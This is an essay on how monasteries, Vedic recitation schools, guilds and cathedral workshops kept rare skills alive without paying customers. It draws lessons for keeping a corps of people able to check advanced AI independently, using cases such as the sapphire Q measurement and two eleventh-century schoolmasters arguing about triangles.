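# How institutions have kept rare expertise alive without market demand, and what this implies for human checking of advanced AI

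## Why some expertise has no buyers, and why it may still be needed

Most skilled trades last because people pay for them. Patients pay dentists and airlines pay mechanics, and newcomers spend years learning the work because they expect to be paid too. Market demand for a skill means that customers or employers will pay enough for it to keep people learning it.

Some skills matter even though they have little or no market demand. Hardly anyone will pay for the ability to recite a very long text without error, to rebuild a timber shrine by old methods, or to judge whether a nuclear warhead would still work when its owners no longer test it. Where such abilities have lasted for generations, a monastery, academy, workshop, shrine or state has usually fed or paid the people who practise them. These arrangements vary, as do the losses that came with them. They are newly relevant because AI systems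 now do a growing share of skilled work, while many people still want some human to be able to tell whether that work is right.

### How a valuable skill loses its buyers

Expertise sometimes benefits people who never paid for it. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, gives the orthodox definition of a pure public good as one that is equally available to every member of the community. An engineer who finds a mistake in a published safety standard protects everyone who later crosses a bridge built to the corrected standard. None of them will pay her, since each can reasonably hope that somebody else will.

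A need can also be real but rare. *Resource allocation with probabilistic individual preferences* gives the example of a householder who cannot say how much fire-fighting he will want unless he knows whether his house will burn. In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, the economist Burton Weisbrod (1964) considered what policy should follow for services that people buy individually but seldom and unpredictably, such as hospital care or a visit to a national park, and that are hard to restart once stopped. People who never fall ill still gain from having a hospital within reach, but nobody can bill them for that. Fees therefore understate what the hospital is worth, and a subsidy may serve the public even where no private firm could make a profit.

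Skills are harder to restart than parks. A closed park is still there, but when a craft stops, its practitioners get rusty, retire and die. If training takes ten years, no amount of money will buy a competent person next month. Defenders of any dying trade could invoke Weisbrod's argument, though, because it shows only that an unprofitable skill may be worth keeping, not whether a particular one is. To decide whether a particular skill is worth keeping, somebody has to name the event in which people would want it back, and compare how much warning they would get with how long training takes.

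Cheaper substitutes remove buyers in a different way. Printing took over most of the scribe's work, and satellite positioning most of the navigator's. Customers had paid for books and safe passages, and in doing so had also paid to keep people trained, though nobody listed that as a cost. When the substitute arrived, the training stopped too. People still occasionally wanted the old skill in case the machine failed or gave a doubtful answer, but occasional demand rarely supports a career.

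### Why writing it down is not enough

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Tacit knowledge makes it hard for an institution to save money by writing a skill down, letting the practitioners go, and training new ones from the book when the need returns.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that a person may ride a bicycle well with no idea, or a mistaken one, of how he keeps his balance. He attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts without noticing them, and he rides worse if he shifts his attention to them. Polanyi conceded that studying a rider's movements can identify some of these acts and may help in training. But the learner still has to find the knack of combining them, which no instruction supplies.

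Polanyi thought that recognising things works the same way. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but learn to diagnose at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs many years of practice before he can reliably classify a new insect. Recognition often takes manual skill too. A doctor who taps a patient's chest, for example, must both tap well and know what the sound means.

Experimental physicists publish their methods in detail, so their field should be a hard test of this view. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America. He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several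 had tried and a considerable literature already existed. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

Part of the trouble was that competing laboratories kept things secret. But the experts also did not fully understand their own machines. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One group tried to follow the equations and found it impossible. Another group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these groups' lasers worked.

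Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that nobody has troubled to describe, which better notes would preserve. The second is physical skill that people cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle, and the third is knowledge that belongs to a whole society, such as the rules of a language. Notes will not preserve the second and third kinds, so an institution that wants to keep them needs living people in contact with one another.

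Polanyi's answer was apprenticeship. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he argued that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules that the master himself does not know. He concluded that a society that wants to keep such knowledge "must submit to tradition". This is awkward for anyone hoping to train checkers, because an apprentice who copies a master on trust also copies the master's mistakes.

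### Text, technique and judgement

Expertise can survive as a text, which records what people knew or how they worked; as a technique, which is the ability to do the work; or as judgement, which is the ability to tell whether someone else's result is right. An institution that tries to preserve expertise may keep any one of these and lose the others.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reconstructs, from interviews, physicists' attempts to reproduce a Russian measurement. The Q, or quality factor, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away, and physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million in sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but before the summer of 1999 nobody outside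 Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million.

A book by the Moscow group had been available in English for most of that time, since 1985. It even mentioned that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the supporting thread touched the crystal. But there is no vocabulary for how much fat to use. The Glasgow physicists learned by watching a Moscow colleague, whom Collins calls Chekhov, grease fine silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. They said they mostly learned patience. Chekhov would make tiny changes to the set-up for days before he believed a reading that they would have accepted after a morning.

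The Glasgow team believed the Russian figures before they could measure such high values themselves. A few days in Moscow in the summer of 1998 convinced them, although they saw no high value measured there. They kept believing the figures through months of failure. They spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions on one crystal, then Chekhov looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that it was worse than he had told them. In June 1999, with Chekhov back in Glasgow, they finally measured a Q above 100 million.

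So these physicists could recognise a good result before they could produce one. It is less clear how far that generalises. They were already experienced experimenters, and they largely judged the care and honesty of the people in front of them; Collins remarks that cheating would have been very easy. Mistakes in this experiment also tend to lower the reading and seldom raise it, so a high reading was easier to trust.

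People still disagree about whether someone can judge a skill without having practised it or anything like it. Collins (2004) argued in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that people can learn to converse expertly about a practical skill by spending time among practitioners, without being able to do the work. Collins and Robert Evans later suggested that this is the expertise that matters in peer review. A critic of their book disagreed in Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, arguing that a physicist from a different field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass for a specialist in conversation, because the experience of doing physics counts for more. The critic is probably right when the result is new, because fluency in a field's talk helps someone know what its members already believe but is much less useful for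 judging a claim they have not yet settled.

Both sides agree, though, that even people who can talk fluently about a field without practising it learn from those who do, and this matters more to institutions than the quarrel does. The review of the same book in American Scientist (2008) describes this kind of expertise as "parasitical". Once practice stops, the supply of good judges can hardly last much longer than the people who remember it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design ceased and no new generation learned from the old designers, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb.

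### What AI adds to the problem

Juniors usually learn while doing paid routine work, because employers seldom pay people just to learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models this arrangement in an economy where people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice who works with an expert accepts lower pay in exchange for acquiring that expert's skill. If software lets the expert work without a novice, the novice loses both the job and the chance to learn.

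There is still little evidence that this is happening. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites work by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on technological change that favours senior workers over junior ones. Both teams suspect that tacit knowledge protects the senior workers. The harm to early-career workers would do lasting damage to what one generation passes to the next only if it persists.

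Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the broken pipeline the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, the cost of automating a task falls fast as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of human verification stays tied to people's time and experience. The amount of work to verify then grows, while fewer people gain the experience to verify it. They warn that if AI is used to check AI, the two systems may share blind spots and so agree on the same mistake.

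Regulators and chatbot companies still want people to check AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act mandates effective human oversight and that chatbot companies tell users to check the answers. They also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills needed for such checking, a worry Bainbridge raised about human operators in 1983.

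All the ways that expertise loses buyers apply to human checking of AI. AI does the everyday work more cheaply. The errors that only a skilled outsider would catch may be rare. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm that deploys an unverified system keeps the gains while spreading the risk. The firm therefore has little reason to pay for the outsider.

That outsider would supply an independent check, which is narrower than "human oversight" in general. An independent check is a judgement of whether work is correct that does not rely on the system that produced it or on that system's owner. A user who finds a model's explanation persuasive has not made one, and neither has the developer's own test team. In the sapphire episode, Glasgow's early confidence rested on the Moscow group itself. An Australian group that reported repeating the result in July 1999, with a tungsten wire as support,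 came much closer to an independent check.

Providing such checks dependably would probably take a standing corps, meaning a permanent, paid body of trained people who stay ready even when nobody needs them. A fire brigade is the familiar example, but firefighters get practice from real fires. People whose skills go unused for years need another way to maintain them, and older institutions have tried several.

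### Six questions to ask of each institution

The institutions differ so much that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. Who pays? Donors, a state, land or customers who want something else can all stand in for a market, and any of them can stop.
2. How do newcomers enter? A skill with excellent masters and no pupils has one generation left.
3. What real work keeps the skill in use? Exercises may do, but people can get good at exercises.
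4. How does anyone test competence? If the only judges are the masters themselves, a slow decline may escape everybody's notice.
5. What happens when the chain is interrupted? Some skills come back from books and surviving objects, and others come back changed.
6. What did the institution lose? It may have kept the text and lost the technique, or kept the technique and lost the ability to say why it works.

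The seven cases are monasteries and Vedic schools; guilds and cathedral workshops; learned academies; the named masters whom Japan and Korea support; the Ise Shrine in Japan; the American nuclear weapons laboratories; and the pilots, reactor operators and navigators who are required to practise. They are useful to compare because they rely on different mechanisms, from recitation to scheduled rebuilding to compulsory practice. But they are not a random sample, and institutions that failed early left fewer traces, so we can't estimate from these cases how often such efforts succeed.

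## Monasteries and Vedic schools: preserving texts by copying and recitation

A Benedictine monastery could keep people copying books for centuries because it never had to sell any. The monks needed books for worship and study, and the monastery's lands fed them while they wrote. In India, families and schools of Brahmins, the hereditary priestly class, preserved the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, by memorizing them and teaching them orally. Both groups preserved words well but were less reliable at preserving the ability to understand them. In one recorded case, two learned men discovered that nobody they knew had that ability.

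### How a Benedictine house kept copying going

Benedict of Nursia wrote his Rule for monks in sixth-century Italy, dividing their day between prayer, manual work and reading. At the start of Lent each monk took a book from the library to read straight through, and during reading hours one or two senior monks walked round to catch anybody idling or gossiping. Benedict did not tell the monks to copy books, but he forbade them to own anything, even a pen, so the monastery had to provide the books they read. A community of forty needed at least forty books and had to replace any that wore out.

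*L'An Mil*, a French teaching booklet on mathematics around the year 1000, describes monks who had a good deal of free time and spent it copying and collecting scraps of logic, rhetoric, astronomy and geometry. They had this time because their monasteries had endowments, property or capital whose income supports an institution indefinitely. A monastery's endowment was mostly farmland that kings and nobles had given in return for prayers. Tenants sent food and rent, and the herds supplied animal skin for parchment. Around 700, the monks of Wearmouth and Jarrow in northern England made three complete Bibles. The one that survives has more than a thousand leaves, made from the skins of hundreds of calves.

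Monasteries took in adults as novices, who spent a year on probation. They also took in young children given by their parents, and could spend ten years teaching a boy Latin and handwriting before needing any useful work from him. Gerbert of Aurillac, the best mathematician in tenth-century Latin Europe and later Pope Sylvester II, entered his monastery as a child.

In larger houses, the scribes shared a copying room. One monk might divide a long book among several scribes, and another would compare the finished copy with the exemplar, the book they had copied from. Houses lent each other exemplars but worried about losing them. Lupus, a ninth-century abbot of Ferrières who constantly borrowed books to correct his own texts, once declined to send a book because it was too big to hide from robbers. Gerbert wrote to Tours asking for copies of works he lacked, and promised to send the copyists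 parchment and money. Copying therefore sometimes cost money, but Gerbert had to pay only for a single book because the monastery had already paid to train the scribe.

Cassiodorus, a retired Roman official, took more interest in books than Benedict did, but his monastery failed much sooner. He founded Vivarium on his family's estate in southern Italy in the middle of the sixth century. He collected manuscripts for it, wrote the monks a guide to sacred and secular learning called the *Institutions*, and gave them lamps, a sundial and a water clock. At ninety-three he wrote them a spelling manual. He died in the 580s. Papal letters mention the monastery in the 590s, but it then disappears from the record, and its library was scattered.

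Nobody recorded why Vivarium ended. War in Italy probably made its survival harder, but Benedictine houses lived through wars too. When one Benedictine house was destroyed or its monks were driven out, others still followed the same Rule and held copies of the same books, whereas Vivarium depended on the wealth and enthusiasm of its founder, Cassiodorus. His guide survived because monks elsewhere copied it.

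### How many books they made

*Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many manuscripts western Europeans produced in each century. Buringh and van Zanden adjusted their numbers for regions and periods that the evidence under-represents, and they consider the results conservative, according to Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century*. The rounded figures below come from Vikidia's transcription of their article.

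| Century | Estimated manuscripts produced |
| --- | --- |
| 6th | 13,600 |
| 7th | 10,600 |
| 8th | 43,700 |
| 9th | 201,700 |
| 10th | 135,600 |
| 11th | 212,000 |
| 12th | 768,700 |
| 13th | 1,762,000 |

The seventh-century figure is equivalent to about a hundred books a year for all of western Europe. At that rate, a few dozen active monasteries produced most of the books, and a text that none of them wanted could easily disappear. Output fell by a third in the tenth century, after a long period of raids. A fire in 853 had destroyed the library of Saint-Martin at Tours, then one of the richest in the West. The steep growth after 1100 is less relevant here, because by then universities and lay readers were creating a market for books.

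Most of the manuscripts that scribes made have been lost. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont et al., 2022) estimates the losses among medieval tales of heroism and chivalry, using a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. It finds that about nine in ten of the manuscripts have perished, but that about two thirds of the stories survive in at least one copy. These tales were written in vernacular languages, so the proportions may not hold for the Latin texts copied in monasteries. But those texts probably also survived at a higher rate than their manuscripts, because a work can survive the loss of most of its copies if they were kept in different places.

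### Two schoolmasters and a triangle

Euclid's *Elements*, written in Greek around 300 BC, proves several hundred propositions from a short list of definitions and assumptions. The Roman philosopher Boethius translated at least part of it into Latin around the year 500. According to Folkerts (1989), in *Euclid in Medieval Europe*, what remained of that translation included the definitions, the five postulates (Euclid's basic geometrical assumptions) and many propositions from the first four books, nearly all without their proofs. This material survives in four collections, three of which seem to come from the Benedictine house of Corbie in northern France in the eighth century. One of the collections is a version of Cassiodorus's *Institutions*. Król (2012), in *Scientific Heritage*, concluded that before the twelfth century Latin Europe knew no geometrical proofs except those of Euclid's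 first three propositions.

Folkerts also describes a fragment of another translation, which a scribe in north-eastern France wrote out early in the ninth century. Greek geometers labelled the ends of a line with letters, as modern ones do, but Greeks also used letters as numerals. The translator had a good text but did not understand its subject, so he mistook the labels for numbers.

In about 1025 two cathedral schoolmasters, Ragimbold of Cologne and Radolf of Liège, exchanged letters on geometry. Eight of them survive, along with one from a monk to Ragimbold. Both schoolmasters were well known and well taught. Qassiti (2022), in *1010–1028*, notes that Ragimbold had been teaching for more than twenty years and that a poem of the time described him as famous from the ocean to the hills of Rome. Radolf had studied under Fulbert of Chartres, a celebrated teacher, and Liège's school was so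 well known that people called the city the Athens of the North. The correspondence was a contest, and the two men expected others to read it and judge.

They argued longest over the proposition that the interior angles of any triangle add up to two right angles, which schoolchildren now learn. Halleux, in *De Lotharingse wiskundeschool en de opkomst van de Arabisch-Latijnse wetenschap*, traced it to their reading of Boethius's commentary on Aristotle's *Categories*, where Boethius treats it as common knowledge. At least one library in Liège also had the *Geometry I*, one of the Corbie collections, which includes the proposition without a proof.

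Euclid's proof extends one side of the triangle beyond a corner and draws a line through that corner parallel to the opposite side. This line divides the outside angle into two parts, which equal the triangle's other two angles. Together with the triangle's angle at that corner, they make a straight line, which is two right angles.

The step about equal parts depends on an earlier proposition about the angles a line makes when it crosses two parallels. By Folkerts's inventory, the *Geometry I* lacks that proposition. A compiler in Lorraine restored its wording in a new collection during the first half of the eleventh century, again without a proof. But the *Geometry I* did include all five postulates, including the one about parallels from which Euclid derives the missing proposition. So anyone in Liège who knew how to construct a proof would have had the materials for it.

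Radolf showed that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles in only one case. Cutting a square along its diagonal gives two triangles, each with one right angle and two halves of a right angle. For other triangles, he said that the answer was easier to grasp in the mind than to put in writing. In Halleux's account, Ragimbold then proposed checking by number and measurement. But an extract from J. L. Heilbron's *Geometry Civilized* in The Bactra Review attributes a similar idea to Radolf, which was to draw a triangle on parchment, cut out its corners and lay them side by side. This test works only for the triangle that is cut up. Neither man seems to have known that he was missing a proof, which would cover all triangles.

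They also could not agree on what an interior angle was. Ragimbold reasoned that if triangles had interior angles, they must also have exterior ones, and he asked what those were. Today, an exterior angle means the angle between one side and the extension of another. Radolf thought the distinction had to do with flat figures and solid ones such as cubes. Ragimbold decided that an interior angle is smaller than a right angle and an exterior angle is larger, and he reported that Fulbert agreed. Under that definition the proposition is false, because a triangle with angles of 120, 30 and 30 degrees would have only two interior angles, which add up to 60 degrees.

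Ragimbold had a source for this. Halleux points out that Roman land surveyors, whose manuals supplied most of the geometry then in circulation, used the two words for acute and obtuse angles. Ragimbold was applying the surveyors' vocabulary to a theorem from another tradition, and he had nobody to tell him so. Each man consulted the best people he knew, but those people had read the same few books. Their reputations in geometry didn't help either, because they rested on the opinions of other people who could not prove the theorem.

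The two were competent at other things. Asked for the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, Radolf gave 7/5 and Ragimbold gave 17/12, which is within 0.2 per cent of the true value. Radolf also knew that an instrument has to be explained. He had an astrolabe, which measures the height of stars, and he wrote that merely looking at it would do no more good than paintings do a man with sore eyes. Astrolabes were so new to Latin Europe that his letter is the earliest evidence of one there. He could not lend his because he was using it as a model to build another, so he invited Ragimbold to Liège for the feast of Saint Lambert.

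Calculation was better preserved than proof, probably partly because churches used it every year to work out the date of Easter, which depends on both the sun and the moon. A cleric who got the date wrong would see his neighbours celebrate in a different week. No one in a monastery or cathedral needed geometrical proofs, so copyists could pass on Euclid's statements for three hundred years without anyone noticing that the proofs were missing.

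The Romans had barely practised this skill, so it would be unfair to blame the monks for losing it. Latin writers had always been more interested in measuring fields than in Greek proofs. But having the statements in the library did not give the monks the skill. Franco of Liège, writing on squaring the circle around 1050, a generation after the letters, accepted 22/7 as pi without question and still had no notion of proof, according to Halleux. An anonymous writer from the same group did attempt, in a treatise, the problems that Radolf and Ragimbold had raised.

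### How geometry came back

Latin Christendom recovered the skill from outside. Al-Hajjaj translated the *Elements* into Arabic under the caliph Harun al-Rashid, around 800, and made a better translation for a later caliph. Ishaq ibn Hunayn made another, which the mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra revised, and scholars writing in Arabic continued to comment on the book and challenge it. In the twelfth century, Adelard of Bath, Hermann of Carinthia and Gerard of Cremona translated Arabic versions into Latin. Someone in southern Italy or Sicily also translated the whole work directly from Greek, but few people used that translation.

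The most popular of the new versions, which historians call Adelard II, survives in more than fifty manuscripts. Its proofs are mostly abbreviated, and some merely name earlier propositions. Its readers could evidently work from such hints, as Radolf could not have. In the thirteenth century, Campanus of Novara and others kept the book's statements and wrote new proofs for them. The first six books of Euclid became part of the basic curriculum. Latin Europe had recovered the technique as well as the text about a century after the letters, and only because people with a different religion, language and patrons had kept the subject in use.

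### Reciting a text forwards and backwards

A scribe who skips a line leaves a page that looks as good as any other. Vedic teachers, who relied on memory, developed ways of reciting that make such mistakes easier to hear. The oldest of their texts, the Rigveda, is a collection of 1,028 hymns that poets composed more than three thousand years ago. A student learns it as continuous verse, then learns it again as separate words, and may go on to learn it in patterns that repeat and reverse the words. *The Vikṛti Permutations of the Saṃhitā*, an appendix to Borayin Larios's study of Vedic schools in the Indian state of Maharashtra, sets out the traditional patterns. Here are three of them, with numbers for the words of a verse:

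- Krama ("step by step"): 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, and so on.
- Jata ("braid"): 1-2, 2-1, 1-2; then 2-3, 3-2, 2-3; then 3-4, 4-3, 3-4.
- Ghana ("dense"): 1-2, 2-1, 1-2-3, 3-2-1, 1-2-3; then 2-3, 3-2, 2-3-4, 4-3-2, 2-3-4.

A word in the middle of a long verse therefore comes up six times in jata and thirteen times in ghana.

In jata, every pair begins with the last word of the pair before. Suppose a student should chant words 2 and 3 as 2-3, 3-2, 2-3, but accidentally reverses the middle pair and chants 2-3, 2-3, 2-3. The repeated words between pairs are now missing, so a listener can hear the mistake without knowing the verse. Dropping word 3 from the middle pair also removes a repetition, so the listener can hear that mistake too.

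A mistake that the student has thoroughly learned is harder to catch. If he believes that a five-word verse goes 1-2-4-5, he will chant 1-2, 2-1, 1-2, then 2-4, 4-2, 2-4, then 4-5, 5-4, 4-5, following the pattern consistently. Only someone who learned the verse correctly can catch him. The pattern makes this easier because the two reciters disagree over a longer stretch of chanting. The student comes out six words short in jata, with 18 instead of 24, but only one word short in plain recitation. The method therefore needs several reciters who memorized the verse separately, since a master working alone would pass his own error on to his pupils undetected.

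Sanskrit grammar adds another check. Neighbouring words change each other's sounds, somewhat as English speakers say "a pear" but "an apple", so reversing two words alters how they sound. The Rigveda opens with *agnim īḷe*, "I praise Agni" (the god of fire). In jata this becomes *agnim īḷa, īḷe 'gnim, agnim īḷe*. The verb ends differently in the first two pairs, and the god's name loses its first vowel in the second. To get this right, the student must know the separate form of each word and the rules for joining them, but he doesn't have to know what the words mean.

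Students had reasons to learn the harder patterns. *Vedic Chanting*, an essay from within the tradition, reports that reciters believed more complex patterns earned more religious merit, with ghana far above jata and jata above krama. Mastery also brought public standing. *Methods of Chanting*, on the website of a Hindu monastic institution in southern India, reports that old inscriptions in the region add a title meaning "knower of krama" to the names of local notables. In Maharashtra today, a person who has mastered krama, jata and ghana may call himself a *ghanapāṭhin*. Other experts can test this claim on the spot by asking him to recite a verse.

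Reciters from distant parts of India who learned from different teachers give almost the same text of the Rigveda. They have also preserved, for well over two thousand years, errors that entered the text before it became fixed. One is the word *pāvaka*, "purifying", which repeatedly breaks the metre of its line. The metre is regular if the first vowel is short and the second long, so scholars infer that the poets said *pavāka*.

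Many Vedic schools have died out. The grammarian Patañjali, writing around the second century BC, counted 21 schools of the Rigveda, 101 of the Yajurveda, a thousand of the Samaveda and nine of the Atharvaveda, each with its own recension, or version, of the text. UNESCO counts thirteen surviving branches of recitation out of more than a thousand. Patañjali's thousand looks like a round figure for "very many", so the true proportion is uncertain, but the loss was plainly large. Some recitation techniques have fallen out of use too. Tradition lists eight elaborate patterns besides krama, but Larios found only jata and ghana still practised in Maharashtra, and only for the Rigveda and Yajurveda. The other six survive as diagrams.

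### Whether the reciters understood the words

Indian scholars were arguing about this long before Radolf and Ragimbold. The *Nirukta*, a treatise on difficult Vedic words by Yāska, who probably lived in the fifth or fourth century BC, reports Kautsa's opinion that the Vedic mantras have no meaning. Kautsa argued that the words of a mantra have a fixed order, which no one may change even where the sense would stay the same, and that other texts tell the priest what to do at each point of a ritual, so the mantra adds no instruction. He also argued that some mantras are absurd if they mean anything, as when the priest asks an axe not to hurt the thing he is about to cut with it. Finally, he objected that mantras contradict each other, since one declares that there is a single Rudra and another that there are thousands, and that they contain words nobody can explain.

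Yāska answered that the mantras use the same words as ordinary speech and so must have meaning. He pointed out that ordinary speech also has fixed phrases and contradictions. He said the obscure words were no more at fault than a post that a blind man fails to see. He also quoted a verse comparing a man who has learned the Veda without its meaning to a post that carries a load, so he evidently thought such men existed.

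Yāska's argument that the mantras have meaning is stronger than Kautsa's that they have none, but Kautsa's view shows how unfamiliar the words had already become to the people who chanted them. The training allowed for this. A reciter who does not think about the sense will not be tempted to improve it, whereas a scribe who half understands a sentence may "correct" it into something else. The drawback is that a perfect reciter may be unable to explain what a line means. The tradition left that to other disciplines, including grammar and etymology, which is why Yāska wrote his treatise. In his account, the earliest sages had direct insight, and their successors, who lacked it, had to compile word lists and teaching texts.

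### When the patron goes

Vedic reciters train for many years and have always needed someone to support them during that time. In Maharashtra, the Maratha rulers used to do this by giving Brahmins land and administrative posts, according to Reading Religion's review of Larios's *Embodying the Vedas*. The British took over most of the Maratha lands in 1818. Larios visited twenty-five schools in the state and traced their ties to donors and accrediting bodies. India's central government now contributes through a foundation at Ujjain, set up in 1987, which supports residential schools and individual teachers with a few pupils each. Temples, religious trusts and private donors also pay. Support now comes from more sources than one royal house, but nearly all of these patrons pay because they consider the Vedas sacred or part of the nation's heritage, so a change in religious feeling or politics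 could affect most of them at once.

English monasteries looked safer than that, but all of them had closed by 1540. In the 1530s there were about 800 religious houses in England and Wales, many of them centuries old. Each had its own lands, so a fire or a bad abbot could ruin one without harming the others. But they all held their property under one king, Henry VIII, and belonged to a church whose head he had just rejected. In 1536 Parliament gave him the houses with incomes below £200 a year. The larger ones surrendered under pressure, ending with Waltham Abbey in March 1540. The Crown took the endowments and sold much of the land. Most of the monks received pensions, but no novices replaced them.

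By the time England closed its monasteries, printers, universities and foreign monasteries had copies of many of the books, so the damage to learning was smaller than it would have been in 900. The damage was severe for works that existed only in English monasteries. John Bale, a former friar who approved of the closures, complained in 1549 that buyers had used the pages to scour candlesticks and clean boots. He knew of a merchant who had bought two fine libraries for forty shillings, used them as wrapping paper for ten years, and had enough left for ten more.

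## Guilds and cathedral workshops: apprenticeship with and without customers

Guild craftsmen, unlike monks, lived by selling what they made. A craft guild was an association of the masters of one trade in one town, and the town or its ruler usually gave them the sole right to practise that trade there. Most guild skills had plenty of customers, so guilds cannot show how a skill survives without any. They do show how sales paid for long training and what happened to the training when sales stopped. In the sixteenth century, people largely stopped paying for new cathedrals, but a few of the cathedral masons' workshops kept going and still train stonecutters.

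### From apprentice to master

A boy's training began with an indenture, a contract between his family and a master. On the Continent it usually ran for three or four years, while an English law of 1563 required seven. Some parents paid the master a premium at the start. In London, premiums were paid for 74 per cent of engravers' apprentices but only 17 per cent of blacksmiths', according to figures that the economists de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018) collected from historians. A family without money could sometimes offer extra years of the boy's work instead. A seventeenth-century apprentice also promised not to run away, not to fornicate and to keep his master's secrets.

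An apprentice started with deliveries, cleaning and guarding the shop. Masters explained little, and apprentices learned mostly by watching, which the historian Steffens calls "stealing with their eyes". As a boy improved, his master trusted him with more expensive materials and more important customers.

When an apprentice's term ended, he became a journeyman and worked for wages in other men's shops. Many guilds made journeymen travel from town to town for several years. Only masters could open their own workshops. To become one, a journeyman often had to make a masterpiece, by which the existing masters judged him. He also paid an entry fee, which averaged more than a year's income, as the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie reports in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*.

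This arrangement is risky for the master because teaching costs money early and pays off late. Suppose a boy costs his master £4 a year more than his work is worth for three years, then brings in £4 a year more than he costs for the next four. The master is £12 down after three years, breaks even after six and makes a profit only in the seventh. If the boy leaves after four years for a rival who can afford to offer full wages because he never paid for the teaching, the first master has lost £8.

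Masters could cheat too, by using a boy for errands and teaching him nothing. Holding back some of the boy's pay until the end can discourage him from leaving early, but as de la Croix and colleagues point out, it also gives the master a reason to get rid of him just before the money falls due.

Guild monopolies helped pay for the training. By limiting the number of masters, a guild could keep the prices customers paid higher than open competition would have allowed. Young men put up with years of low wages partly because they hoped to earn the extra income themselves. But every master received this income, including those who taught badly or not at all.

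### Whether the training needed guilds

Epstein (1998) argued in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that guilds existed mainly to enforce apprenticeship contracts. A guild could fine or boycott a master who poached another master's apprentice, and it found a new master for an apprentice whose first master had died. Epstein noted that the earliest references to craft guilds always concern apprenticeship, and that more English apprentices left early as the guilds lost influence in the late eighteenth century. In his view, guilds lasted more than five hundred years because they worked, and ended only because national governments abolished them.

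Ogilvie thinks guilds lasted because they suited their members and the rulers who took a share of the profits. For her book *The European Guilds* (2019), she gathered 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies. She found that 60 per cent of Italian guilds had no training requirements, and that between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out. Nearly all guilds shut out women and Jews, however capable. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), she also compared the same trades in different countries. Linen weavers, scythe makers and lace makers had guilds in much of Germany, Austria and Spain, but in many parts of England, the Low Countries and Switzerland people learned these trades without them.

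She reports that in the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had served a proper apprenticeship. A quarter had bought or obtained special privileges, and a third were masters' sons who had never been apprentices. Among the ribbon makers of Rouen, fewer than one in ten had come through a guild apprenticeship.

These figures are weaker evidence of poor skill than they look, because a master's son could learn at his father's bench, and Epstein mentions that families needed no formal contract for this. But learning from a father does not explain the third of Rouen's masters who got in through privileges, and not everyone thought the sons had learned much. In 1681 a merchant in Thuringia said he avoided the town weavers because masters' sons there had hardly travelled, had made no masterpiece and did not know how to do anything.

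The drop-out figures are also ambiguous, because an apprentice who had learned the trade in five years had little reason to finish his seven-year term. Many London apprentices left early, but de la Croix and colleagues cite research by Patrick Wallis which suggests that master and apprentice had often agreed to part. Of those who left early, 22 per cent had moved to another master.

Epstein's own evidence weakens his claim that guilds were essential to training. To show that guild monopolies were incomplete, he cites Vienna in 1736, where only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. Unless the others had all trained with guild masters first, many people were learning trades outside the guilds. Ogilvie's view that training did not need guilds is more convincing. Epstein was right that training needed somebody to enforce a long contract, but a court could do this,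 and so could a town where everyone would hear about a master who cheated his apprentices.

Guilds were least reliable at judging competence. The masters who examined a candidate might be his relatives or might gain from his fee, and guild inspectors had to judge their own colleagues' cloth. One German inspector complained in 1660 that the inspection was done very badly and that "when one says anything about it, one incurs great enmity". Wholesale merchants often rechecked the goods. They could be strict because they were spending their own money and did not have to live among the weavers. A skill without buyers has no such merchants, so an institution preserving such a skill must find strict judges elsewhere.

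### Learning from more than one master

De la Croix and colleagues asked why techniques spread faster in Europe than in China or India, where boys mostly learned from relatives. In their model, every craftsman has his own method. The costs of these methods vary at random, following an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*k*, where *k* is the amount of knowledge in the economy. An apprentice who can watch several masters adopts the cheapest method he sees. If *m* masters each learned separately, the lowest of their costs will average 1/(*mk*).

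If shoemakers take twelve hours on average to make a pair of boots, an apprentice who learns from one master can expect to take twelve hours himself, six if he learns from two masters, and four if he learns from three. But if the second master is his uncle, and both masters learned from the boy's grandfather, they probably use the same method and the second adds almost nothing. By the seventeenth century, relatives trained only between 7 and 28 per cent of London's apprentices. In the model, guilds therefore do better than clans, but worse than an open market in which the state enforces contracts and nobody restricts entry.

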